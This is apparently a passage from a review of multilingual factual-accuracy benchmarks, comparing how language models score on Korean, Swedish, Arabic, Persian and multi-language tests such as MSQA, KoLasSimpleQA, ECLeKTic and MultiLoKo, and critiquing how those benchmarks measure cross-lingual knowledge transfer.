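One example shows how reasoning can help. The question is which of South Korea's "first-generation new towns" has low density and many houses with gardens. Without reasoning, HCX SEED answered Sanbon. With reasoning, it listed the five towns in the group, compared them and correctly chose Ilsan. Qwen 3-32B failed to identify which towns belonged to the group, and its reasoning ended with "Hannam New Town", which does not exist.

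### Swedish

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) presents 1,293 Swedish questions that two student assistants wrote by hand, checking each other's work. Most are about people who hosted *Sommar i P1*, a long-running radio programme in which a different public figure presents each episode. The rest are about sports events such as the Vasaloppet ski race. The assistants used Wikipedia, official event sites and established news outlets, and a person translated every question into English. Some questions are easy, such as which singing competition Tusse represented Sweden in (Eurovision). Others are obscure even in Sweden, such as which brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan race (Husqvarna).

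This test resembles SimpleQA, but its score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Declining therefore scores zero, just like a wrong answer, and a long response has more chances to include the right words.

| Model | Score in Swedish (%) | Score in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3-8B with further Swedish training | 23.1 | 13.0 |
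| EuroLLM 9B | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 19.0 | 20.4 |

Two models nearly matched Gemma 3-27B, which is about three times their size, and the two-point gap is within the margin of error. One was EuroLLM, from a family of models built for European languages, and the other was a version of Llama that AI Sweden trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text. But Kunz notes that Gemma gives more concise answers than EuroLLM, so EuroLLM's score is probably too high relative to Gemma's.

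The two Llama models offer a cleaner comparison because they are the same size and one is built on the other. The original answered 257 of the Swedish questions correctly, and AI Sweden's version answered 299. The newer model got 134 questions right that the original had missed, but it missed 92 (36%) of those the original had got right. The gains were mostly on questions about people little known outside Sweden, such as television presenters and actors. The losses are harder to explain. For example, only the original correctly answered that the Gothenburg half marathon starts in Slottskogen park, although AI Sweden's version had more Swedish training and the race is presumably more prominent in Swedish text than in English. Some of these changes may come from lucky guesses, since any retraining would alter a few borderline answers, but that seems unlikely to explain the loss of more than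 a third of the original's correct answers.

(AI Sweden's model scored only 13.0% in English because it kept answering in Swedish, and the scoring marked those answers wrong.)

Gemma's scores in the two languages were nearly identical, but it didn't always get the same questions right. Of the questions it got right in each language, it got only 68% right in the other. A model can therefore be equally accurate in Swedish and English and still give Swedish users wrong answers to many questions that it would answer correctly in English.

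### Arabic

Alansari and Luqman, at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, created two Arabic tests. For the earlier one, *AraHalluEval* (2025), they took 300 Arabic questions from TyDiQA, a question-answering dataset, and had native speakers mark the errors in 12 models' answers. They also tested the models on summarizing news articles.

The questions are scored by the average number of factual errors per answer. One answer can contain several errors, so these scores are not comparable with incorrect rates. GPT-4o averaged 0.36 errors. Allam, a 7B Arabic model, averaged 0.73, fewer than any of the four multilingual models without special reasoning abilities. The four Arabic models averaged 1.00 and those four multilingual models 1.15, but Noon, another Arabic model, had the most errors of all 12 models, with 1.41.

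A side experiment is more relevant to whether English rates carry over. Alansari and Luqman translated TruthfulQA, an English test built around common misconceptions, into Arabic by hand and ran five models on both versions. In this experiment, they counted any response that did not match the reference answer as a hallucination.

| Hallucinated responses (%) | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.8 | 42.5 |
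| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 52.4 | 49.7 |
| o3 | 64.9 | 54.8 |
| Allam | 66.6 | 61.6 |

All five models, including Allam, did worse in Arabic, by about five points on average. They ranked in the same order in both languages, so the English result would have been a good guide to the Arabic one on translated questions about misconceptions. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of questions about the Arab world.

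*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) is an Arabic test of 827 questions. Alansari and Luqman first collected 1,500 questions, most from native speakers and a few from TruthfulQA, and discarded 347 that were unclear, unverifiable or duplicates. They ran 17 models on the rest and kept the 327 questions that at least three models had answered with a hallucination. They then added 500 new questions of the kinds the models had got wrong. About 37% of the final set concerns Arab culture, and fewer than half are plain factual questions. Others contain traps, such as "When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule?", which falsely presupposes that the country was a colony. Some have no factual answer, such as one on the colour of happiness. In this respect the test is closer to TruthfulQA than to SimpleQA.

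*HalluScore* defines the hallucination rate differently from the usual way in this field, as the share of *all* answers that present something false as fact. Correct answers, "I don't know" and hedged wrong answers all count as no hallucination, although SimpleQA would grade the hedged wrong answers as incorrect. The paper reports neither the percentage correct nor the abstention rate, so a low hallucination rate could mean that a model often answers correctly or that it often declines to answer.

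GPT-5 had the lowest hallucination rate by this measure, at 25%, followed by Claude Opus 4 at 33%. The four Arabic models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, ranged from 69% for Allam to 85% for Noon. The figures are better evidence of how the models rank than of how often they hallucinate in ordinary use, because the same 17 models were used to help select the 327 questions. Oddly, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated in 80% of its answers, about as often as the 6.7B Arabic model Jais, while the smaller o4-mini did so in 46%.

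On the questions about Arab culture, all 13 non-Arabic models hallucinated more than they did overall, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The Arabic models' rates changed less, from 4 points lower to 5 points higher. This fits the idea that they have relatively more local knowledge, although three of them were already near 80% overall and had little room to get worse. The Arabic models still did not come out ahead on these questions, where GPT-5's rate was 33% and the Arabic model Allam's was 69%.

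### Persian

The Persian tests are less like SimpleQA. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on three sets of questions about Iranian culture. One set has 500 questions about everyday life, taken from an existing short-answer dataset. The team at Georgetown University made the other two by turning existing datasets into short-answer questions. One of these has 592 short stories, each ending with something the model has to identify, such as a drum played at a New Year celebration. The other has 535 questions about social norms, such as what people do in a bazaar (bargain). Every response is graded right or wrong, with no separate grade for declining to answer.

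GPT-5 judged the responses, and a separate program measured how close each one was in meaning to the reference answer. In 29 of the 30 published model results for the stories and the norms, the similarity score is exactly five points higher than the judge's score. Two independent measurements would hardly ever produce that pattern, so the judge's scores are safer to use.

| Correct according to GPT-5 (%) | Everyday life | Stories | Social norms |
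|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.6 | 60.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 74.1 | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 48.6 | 44.3 |
| Dorna (Persian, 8B) | 47.8 | 9.5 | 15.3 |

The judge is not very reliable either. Three people graded 70 of GPT-5's responses to the everyday questions, and the judge's grades matched the majority's 82% of the time. Over 85% of the human grades were "correct", so a judge that marked every response "correct" would have matched at least as often. The judge also gave Maral-7B, a Persian model, 33% on the stories, although Iranmanesh and colleagues describe its responses as often repetitive or meaningless.

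Even so, the large gaps are probably real. The six models adapted to Persian did poorly on all three sets, and Gemma, which had not been adapted, beat all six on everyday life and social norms. The researchers suggest three reasons: the Persian models are small, some were trained on machine-translated text, and the adaptation came late in training, at a stage that teaches a model how to respond more than it teaches new facts. The low scores on social norms may also be partly due to questions with several valid answers. For example, many things are normal in a bazaar, but the reference allows only one answer. SimpleQA's rules would have excluded such a question.

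In Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *PerHalluEval*, the models don't write answers at all. The researchers took 4,000 questions from PQuAD, a Persian question-answering dataset, and had three models write a false answer to each. They kept the false answer that GPT-4o found most believable, and human checks left 3,829 questions. The 12 models under test then saw a question with either the true or the false answer and had to reply yes or no. This measures whether a model can recognise a false answer, with no option to decline. (A second part of the test does the same with summaries of news articles.)

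Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 81% of the false answers but accepted only 47% of the true ones. Dorna2, a Persian model, accepted 97% of the true answers but rejected only 4% of the false ones. It hardly distinguished true from false, since its two rates average about 51% and a model that accepted every answer would average 50%. PersianMind, another Persian model, performed similarly. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected only 43% of the false answers, even though it had written two-fifths of them.

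Hosseini and colleagues report no significant difference in hallucination between models trained specifically for Persian and the others. Together with the results from *TARAZ*, this suggests that a model advertised as Persian shouldn't be expected to be more accurate in Persian for that reason, at least among the small models available so far. The best Korean models show that a local developer can do much better.

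## How uneven is one model across many languages?

The Korean, Swedish, Arabic and Persian tests use different rules, judges and models, so their scores can't show whether a model knows more about Korea than about Iran. That comparison requires a single test with native questions in many languages. The broadest recent one in SimpleQA's format is MSQA, the test of cultural knowledge on which GPT-5.5 ranked highest on one score and Claude Opus 4.7 on another.

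### How MSQA works

Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, the research group M-A-P and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications collected 1,064 native questions in eleven languages. One Russian question is where and when the first congress of zemstvo (local government) doctors in Tver opened, and one Malay question is how many times mourners strike a gong in a Murut burial custom. The English questions are also about local culture, such as the symbol in the maker's mark Wade Pottery introduced in 1947.

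The team built the test in five stages. They first gathered material in each language, from sources such as Wikipedia, Japan's National Diet Library, France's official database of laws and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Native speakers then wrote questions from this material and linked to a source for each answer. In the third stage, automated checks compared the answers with search results and looked for ambiguous wording. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's own Doubao also tried each question five times, and questions they got right in more than three runs went back to be replaced or reclassified. Next, reviewers looked for one or two further sources per answer. The paper calls these reviewers experts, but the team chose them for their language skills and education rather than subject expertise. Finally, native speakers checked the questions again for accuracy and offensive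 content.

These checks did not catch every flawed question. The rules require a single right answer, but one question asks which Brazilian idiom expresses anger and irritation, and there must be several such idioms. The paper prints its examples in shortened form, so the full question may be narrower.

The choice of models in the third stage probably also affected the results. That stage removed questions that were easy for GPT, DeepSeek and Doubao models, but not those that were easy only for Gemini or Claude models. This may explain some of Gemini's lead.

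### Scores by language

Each of the 21 models answered every question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the responses, including its own, and came first with an F-score of 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.8. The averages below are calculated from an earlier version of the paper, which gives scores in each language for 18 of the models.

| F-score | Questions | Average of 18 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Doubao 2.0 Pro (H) |
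|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 1,064 | 43.4 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 44.3 |
| Portuguese | 80 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| French | 84 | 52.4 | 79.7 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 48.0 |
| English | 151 | 51.5 | 74.9 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 53.3 |
| Spanish | 80 | 51.2 | 68.2 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 52.1 |
| Russian | 92 | 45.3 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 59.0 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
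| Indonesian | 81 | 41.3 | 62.9 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 61.3 | 42.6 |
| Chinese | 150 | 39.2 | 56.8 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 11.3 | 55.7 |
| Korean | 86 | 38.8 | 73.9 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 34.0 |
| Thai | 95 | 37.4 | 71.0 | 58.5 | 51.0 | 16.9 | 30.9 |
| Malay | 82 | 34.6 | 70.4 | 51.8 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 33.4 |
| Japanese | 83 | 27.2 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 42.0 | 27.6 |

All 18 models score unevenly across languages. The gap between a model's best and worst language is 22 points for GPT-5.5, 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 for Claude Opus 4.7. The test also sorts its questions into five topics, such as history and social norms, and no model's scores differ by more than about 13 points across topics.

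However, much of the variation between languages comes from differences in question difficulty. Fifteen of the 18 models score lowest in Japanese, which suggests that the Japanese questions are harder. Chen and colleagues agree, saying that the Japanese set has more questions about obscure history and beliefs, while the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier than most. Difficulty has a large effect on scores in this test. Eight representative models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones.

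Comparing each model with the average for the same language removes most of this effect. Gemini scores 26.9 points higher in French than in Japanese, but the average model scores 25.1 points higher, so Gemini is about equally far ahead in both. Doubao scores 56.1 in Portuguese and 27.6 in Japanese, which is close to average in both languages. It is 16.5 points above average in Chinese, but in the other ten languages it stays between 6.5 points below average and 2.6 above.

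The models are still uneven by this measure. GPT-5.5 is more than 20 points above average in Korean, Thai and Japanese but only about four points above it in Spanish and Indonesian. Most languages have 80 to 95 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly ten points, so small differences may be due to chance.

The models average 37.4 on the Thai questions, six points below the average for the whole test. If the Thai questions are easier than most, this gap probably understates how much worse the models do in Thai.

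Claude Opus 4.7 beats its predecessor, Opus 4.6, by 17 points in Portuguese and 13 in Indonesian, but trails it by 33 in Chinese, 34 in Thai and 28 in Russian. Many of its abstentions were probably in those last three languages, which would lower its F-score there regardless of how much knowledge it has. That is a more likely explanation than the new version having lost most of the old one's knowledge about China.

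### Changes in rank

Chen and colleagues also compared how models ranked on SimpleQA, Chinese SimpleQA and MSQA, and described the differences as a dramatic reordering. Qwen3.5-Plus was second on both older tests and eighth on MSQA. Doubao 2.0 Pro in its medium setting was third on Chinese SimpleQA and seventh on MSQA. GPT-5.2 rose from seventh on SimpleQA to third on MSQA.

The changes in rank look smaller when measured in points. Seven models, including Qwen3.5-Plus and the medium Doubao, have MSQA scores between 38.6 and 42.1, so a difference of a point or two can move a model several places. GPT-5.2's rise past Qwen3.5-Plus is more convincing, because it scored 45.4 to Qwen's 40.4. But Qwen3.5-Plus's English score on SimpleQA could have been inflated. Epoch AI suspects that a different Qwen model was trained on the SimpleQA questions, and if Qwen3.5-Plus was too, its SimpleQA rank was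 too high.

### Types of error

The team sorted 43,536 wrong responses into six types. (The incorrect rates of the 18 models imply about 48,750 wrong responses, so the count probably comes from an earlier round with fewer models.)

| Type of error | Share of wrong responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong custom, belief, object or symbol | 47.3 |
| Wrong historical event, person or period | 21.1 |
| Wrong local term or idiom | 19.0 |
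| Wrong number or date | 6.6 |
| Fixed expression taken literally | 3.3 |
| Wrong law or institution | 2.6 |

In a typical error of the first type, the model gets the region right but names a more famous custom or dish from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is identifying specific local things, and note that the mix of errors is similar for every model.

The mix of error types may reflect the questions more than the models, because the team assigned the types partly by what each question asked for. About 55% of the questions are about beliefs, social norms or cultural products, 25% about history and 21% about language. The errors split in nearly the same way, with 47% for customs and symbols, 21% for history and 22% for the two language types together. A model that failed equally often on every topic would produce a similar split.

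### Does training data explain the differences?

The researchers attribute the differences between languages to training data. They call this the "locality effect", meaning that a model answers most accurately about the cultures its training text covers best.

The raw scores don't fit this explanation well. English has by far the most text online, yet only two of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-Next, have their best score in English. Japanese has far more text than Malay or Indonesian but lower scores than either. Differences in question difficulty between languages may be hiding the effect of training data, but in that case the raw scores are not evidence for that effect.

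Doubao's results are better evidence, since easy questions can't explain its lead over the average model in Chinese. ByteDance presumably trains Doubao on a lot of Chinese text, and Doubao also leads on Chinese culture in Chinese SimpleQA.

Chen and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by testing two small models of the same size on the 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, which its developers built for French, got 13.1% right (11 questions), and the general multilingual model Qwen3-1.7B got 3.6% right (3 questions). The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only eight questions, and the models differ in design as well as in training data. The researchers treat the comparison as evidence of a trend, not as a controlled experiment.

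They could not measure how often the relevant facts appear in each model's training text, because the developers of the leading models don't publish it. OLMo's training text is public, so *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) could count how often facts appeared in it and compare the counts with how reliably the model recalled those facts at six points during training. The model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, both across all the languages together and within individual ones. This makes the explanation plausible in general, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between, say, GPT-5.5's Korean and Indonesian scores comes from training data.

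### Widely documented and local facts

An older test, KoLasSimpleQA, roughly measures how widely people have documented a subject by counting the links from its Wikipedia article to articles on the same subject in other languages. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, took their questions from Wikipedia in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. For each language, they based "general" questions on the 400 articles with the most such links, and "language-specific" questions on 400 random articles with none.

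GPT-4o then used simple relations from the articles, such as "Lombardy, capital, Milan", to write questions, which it translated into English. It also filtered out faulty questions, and two native speakers answered the rest without seeing the reference answer. The team kept a question if both speakers agreed that the reference answer was correct, which left 1,306 general and 841 language-specific questions.

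The general questions are easy because the team did not remove those that strong models could answer. One of the Korean questions asks which continent the Nile flows through. A Thai language-specific question asks who founded the Pheu Thai Ruam Palang party.

The twelve models averaged 73% correct on the general questions and 18% on the language-specific ones. (The 18% is calculated from the results for each language. The paper's own averages are one to three points higher for every model, and it doesn't explain why.) The two strongest models scored as follows.

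| Correct (%) | GPT-4o: general | GPT-4o: language-specific | DeepSeek-R1: general | DeepSeek-R1: language-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 94.2 | 52.2 | 93.4 | 52.2 |
| Serbian | 93.2 | 39.2 | 93.2 | 24.1 |
| Arabic | 89.5 | 35.9 | 90.7 | 24.8 |
| Czech | 91.5 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 31.1 |
| Korean | 85.4 | 33.3 | 86.8 | 25.0 |
| Thai | 85.6 | 28.3 | 87.6 | 19.2 |
| Hungarian | 88.2 | 25.2 | 87.6 | 17.3 |
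| Chinese | 95.3 | 21.1 | 96.9 | 51.6 |
| Russian | 85.9 | 21.1 | 92.4 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o's scores on general questions were within ten points of one another across languages, but its scores on language-specific questions spanned 31 points. Chinese was its best language on general questions and tied with Russian as its worst on language-specific ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, barely beat GPT-4o on the general Chinese questions but led by 30 points on the language-specific ones. It did not lead GPT-4o on language-specific questions in any other language.

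The fall from 73% to 18% exaggerates the problem with local knowledge. An article that exists in only one language is usually about something obscure, such as a Vietnamese commune or a small monastery in Montenegro, and few native speakers could answer questions about it either. The best-known local subjects tend to have articles in other languages too, which excludes them from the language-specific questions. A set of equally obscure English questions would show how much of the fall comes from obscurity alone, but the test doesn't have one.

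### Asking in English and asking in reverse

Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on the English translations of the questions. For most languages, most models did better in English on the general questions, but they usually did better in the original language on the language-specific ones.

The first result suggests that these models know some worldwide facts that they can't produce in a language such as Hungarian. The second could mean that they learned local facts only from text in the local language. The translations might also be a cause, because GPT-4o had to spell local names in the Latin alphabet. In a question about two Cantonese opera singers, it used a Mandarin spelling for the pupil, Wu Qianfeng, and a Cantonese one for the teacher, Chan Fei Nong. A model that knew both names in Chinese characters might not recognise these spellings.

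Results on KoSimpleQA were more mixed, with Llama 3.1-70B doing better in English and HCX SEED in Korean. Humans checked the translations, and the questions covered somewhat better-known subjects. Whether English helps with local facts therefore seems to depend on the model, how obscure the facts are and perhaps the quality of the translation.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how robustly models remember facts. Some of the questions come in pairs that ask about the same fact from both ends, such as the capital of Lombardy and the region whose capital is Milan. Language models often learn a fact in only one direction. Among pairs where a model got at least one question right, the researchers measured how often it got both right. (The paper's formula inverts this fraction, but the text makes the intention clear.) The share was much lower for language-specific facts, and the researchers conclude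 that models remember these less robustly.

That doesn't quite follow, because the share falls with accuracy even if robustness stays the same. Suppose that a model's chance of answering one question of a pair correctly has nothing to do with whether it answers the other correctly. With a chance of *a* for each question, the expected share is

a² / (2a − a²) = a / (2 − a)

At GPT-4o's average accuracy, this comes to 82% for the general questions and 19% for the language-specific ones. The difference in the experiment would have to be even larger to show that the models' memory of local facts is less robust, and not just that they know fewer of them.

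One analysis used GPT-4o to split the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B into steps and judge whether each step led to the right answer. When the models got a general question wrong or declined to answer it, their reasoning had often included the right answer. This happened much less often with language-specific questions, which suggests that the models usually lacked those facts altogether.

### What an English score predicts

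How models rank in English is a fair guide to how they rank in most other languages. Across the 18 models on MSQA, the rank correlation with English scores, calculated from the published results, is 0.97 for Spanish and between 0.82 and 0.88 for French, Indonesian, Malay, Japanese and Korean. It is lower for Russian (0.71), Portuguese (0.68), Thai (0.64) and Chinese (0.60). Leaving out Claude Opus 4.7 raises the correlation to 0.80 for Thai and 0.76 for Chinese. Some of the 18 models are very weak, which makes the rankings easier to predict than they would be among the leading models alone.

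These correlations are higher than the rank changes between SimpleQA and MSQA would suggest. One possible reason is that MSQA's English questions are also about local culture, so some of the reordering that Chen and colleagues describe may come from the change of subject rather than language.

Even with a high correlation, the English score can be a poor guide for choosing between two models. GPT-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 have similar F-scores on the English questions, 51.0 and 51.4. But GPT-5.2 leads by 21 points in Korean, 19 in Russian and 17 in Thai, while Kimi leads by 10 in Chinese. Both models answered the same questions in each language, so differences in difficulty between languages don't explain these gaps.

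The English score is even less useful for estimating how often a model will be right in another language. The average model scores 24 points lower in Japanese than in English on MSQA, but nobody knows how much of that gap would remain if the questions were equally difficult.

A translated English test leaves out local facts, so it doesn't solve the problem. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared locally written questions with translated English ones in 31 languages. For the best models, the choice of questions changed some scores by more than 20 points and changed which languages appeared difficult. GPT-4o's Chinese results on KoLasSimpleQA show the same problem within a single language.

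## Is the fact missing, or can the model not reach it in that language?

A wrong answer to a Thai question can mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact in another language and can't recall it in Thai. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), a post about a Google test of the same name, illustrates the second case with the Sarwadharma inscription, an ancient artefact from eastern Java. A model can give the inscription's date, 1269, when asked in Indonesian, but gives much less information about it when asked in Chinese or German. A missing fact requires more training data or a search engine, while translating the question may be enough to recover one learned in another language.

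In a paired test, the model gets the same question in two languages. If it is right in Indonesian and wrong in German, it has learned the fact, and the language of the question is the likely obstacle. If it is wrong in both, the test can't show whether the fact is missing or the model has learned it but can't recall it in either language. Lucky guesses and faulty translations also make the results less reliable.

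### How ECLeKTic works

The method works best with facts that a model has probably read about in only one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia to find such facts for *ECLEKTIC*. In each of 12 languages, they sampled 100 articles from July 2023 that had at least 200 characters, at least 100 views that year and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article.

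Human annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and questions that made sense only next to the article. They also added details a foreign reader would need, changing "Ambev", for example, to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". The team then machine-translated each question into the other 11 languages. A second group of annotators corrected the translations and dropped untranslatable questions, such as those about the meaning of a word. This left 384 questions, each in 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only on the German Wikipedia.

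The models answer closed-book, and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the answers with access to the Wikipedia passage. The main score, *overall success*, is the share of all language versions of the questions that a model answers correctly both in that language and in the source language (the article's language). The *transfer score* is the share of versions answered correctly among only the questions that the model got right in the source language. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language, shown in the calculated column below.

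| Model (%) | Right in source language | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56 | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18 | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9 | 1.6 | 17.2 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro failed on 58% of the versions by this measure. For about 36% of all versions, it did not have the answer even in the source language, and for about 22%, it had the answer there but got the question wrong in the target language. Failures in the source language make up an even larger share of the total for the four small open models.

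The published averages seem to include the source language as one of the 12 targets, where a correct answer counts as transfer by definition. Without those cases, Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score would be about 62% instead of 65%.

All of this depends on Wikipedia being a good guide to what a model was trained on. Goldman and colleagues say they assume that if a fact has an article in only one language, it appeared several times in the model's training data in that language and seldom in others. Either part of this assumption may not hold for a particular fact. A model that learned about Tobias Meister from an English film site would appear to transfer knowledge from German when it had not. To check whether the results depended on choosing obscure topics, the team built a second set of 964 questions from each Wikipedia's most viewed articles, requiring only that at least one of the other languages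 had no equivalent article. The models ranked in the same order on overall success, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%.

### Alphabets and hints

Transfer varied widely between language pairs. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese questions asked in Japanese to 100% for German questions asked in Indonesian. These extremes come from small samples, since only 28 of the questions are originally Portuguese and 16 German. It is clearer that knowledge transferred most easily between languages that share a script. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to German or Italian, did about as well with the European languages as they did with one another. A shared alphabet presumably helps because a name such as Tobias Meister keeps its spelling.

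Script can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, but facts from other sources transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time. One possible reason is that Indian writing in English covers some of the same facts as the Hindi articles, so the model may not have had to transfer them from Hindi.

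Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help.

| Help given with the question | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 |
| Name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Title of the source article, in its own language | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| The source passage, in its own language | 94.3 | 96.0 |

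The general advice made no clear difference, but naming the source language raised overall success by about seven points. The name of a language doesn't contain the answer, so the model must have learned some of these facts but been unable to recall them without a cue. Naming the language could also make guessing easier, for instance by suggesting what kind of surname to expect. The title helped more, though it can reveal the original spelling of a name as well as help the model recall it.

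When given the passage, the model succeeded 94.3% of the time. It could evidently understand the questions, read the source language and answer in the target language, so weak language skills explain few of its failures. The difficulty is in getting the fact from memory. This result doesn't show whether the model had learned the fact, because the passage would help equally with a fact it never learned.

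### Does the transfer score exaggerate the language barrier?

*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a transfer score of 65% does not necessarily mean that a model loses about a third of what it knows when the language changes. Models often get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even in the same language. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly three times out of ten in both German and Korean. After a correct answer in German, the chance of a correct one in Korean is still only 30%, even though the language makes no difference.

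If *s* is a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and that chance is the same in both languages, the expected transfer score is

average of s² / average of s

If the values of *s* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comes to two-thirds, about what the commercial models scored. The score reaches 100% only if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. It also tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate in the source language, even if the effect of changing language stays the same.

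Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times in each language, with three models voting on the grades. They then fitted a straight line relating each question's success rate in the target languages to its rate in the source language. Their measure of transfer is the slope, and a slope of 1 means that the language makes no difference. The slope was about 0.82 for both of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, so the two were about equally good at moving facts between languages. The larger model had a higher transfer score, 61% against 53.5%, because it knew more of the facts. A slope of 0.82 also means that these models lost about a fifth of their accuracy when the language changed, much less than the 39% to 47% that the transfer scores suggest.

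The language barrier is still real, because random variation between attempts would not make Portuguese facts harder to reach in Japanese than in Italian. But the ECLeKTic scores probably overstate its effect, since they count only one attempt per version.

This also changes how to read the progress since 2025. Goldman and Shaham reported 52.6% overall success and a 77.0% transfer score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that it was right in the source language about 68% of the time. That is only four points higher than Gemini 2.0 Pro, so more knowledge alone would explain a small part of the 11-point rise in overall success. The rest came from better transfer, steadier answers or both. Bajpai and colleagues also find clear progress when they measure transfer by the slope. Across their 20 models, average accuracy in the target languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language.

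Transfer scores can differ for other reasons too. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports ECLeKTic scores of 45.3 for GPT-5 and 43.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when questions move from a language with a lot of text online to one with little. Between two languages with a lot of text, the scores are 45.8 and 46.8, so the amount of text in the target language made little difference in this comparison. The Gemini scores are far below Google's 77.0%, so the scoring must differ. On *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a test with questions about music, films and sport, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B has a transfer score of 74.7%, compared with 23.5% on ECLeKTic. A transfer score from one test is therefore a poor predictor of transfer on another set of facts.

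### MultiLoKo and the effect of the question's language

People are more likely to use the local language to ask about local matters than about minor foreign topics, so the practical question is whether asking in English would work better. MultiLoKo allows this comparison in 30 languages and also has a separate set of 500 English questions.

Hupkes and Bogoychev of Meta started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated how local each topic was, and the team dropped the globally known ones. Native speakers wrote questions from the remaining passages, other annotators reviewed them, and two more people answered each one to check it. Human translators then put every non-English question into English and every English question into the other 30 languages. The published results use 250 of the 500 questions per language, and the team kept the rest private.

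In MultiLoKo, the model writes a name, number or other short reply, which must exactly match one of the accepted answers after some automatic tidying. There is no separate grade for declining to answer. Chen and colleagues mistakenly list MultiLoKo as a multiple-choice test in their comparison with MSQA.

Exact matching penalizes models that add extra words to their answers. The chat version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 2.5%, while the version without post-training scored 19.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because its replies did not fit the format, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of the comparisons between languages. The three best models had nearly equal averages.

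| Model | Average score in local languages (%) | Best minus worst language (points) | Loss when local questions are in English (points) | Right in both languages, out of right in either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | 6.1 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | 3.1 | 45 |

All three did worse when local questions were in English, although English is usually a model's strongest language. Formatting may account for part of this, because chat models deviated from the required format most often in English. It is unlikely to explain the loss for the version of Llama 3.1 405B without post-training, which followed the format well. Some weaker models did better in English, including Mixtral 8x22B, which gained about two points. Hindi was an exception among the languages, with higher scores when the questions were in English. Bengali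 was one of the hardest languages for the models, but its questions were among the easiest once translated, which poor command of the language explains better than missing facts.

The last column shows that even the best models were right in both languages on fewer than half of the questions they answered correctly in at least one. Combined with the average scores, this overlap suggests that asking in English would have corrected roughly 13% to 16% of these three models' wrong answers in the local language. This estimate assumes every language matches the average, and it probably includes some questions where rewording in the same language would have helped just as much.

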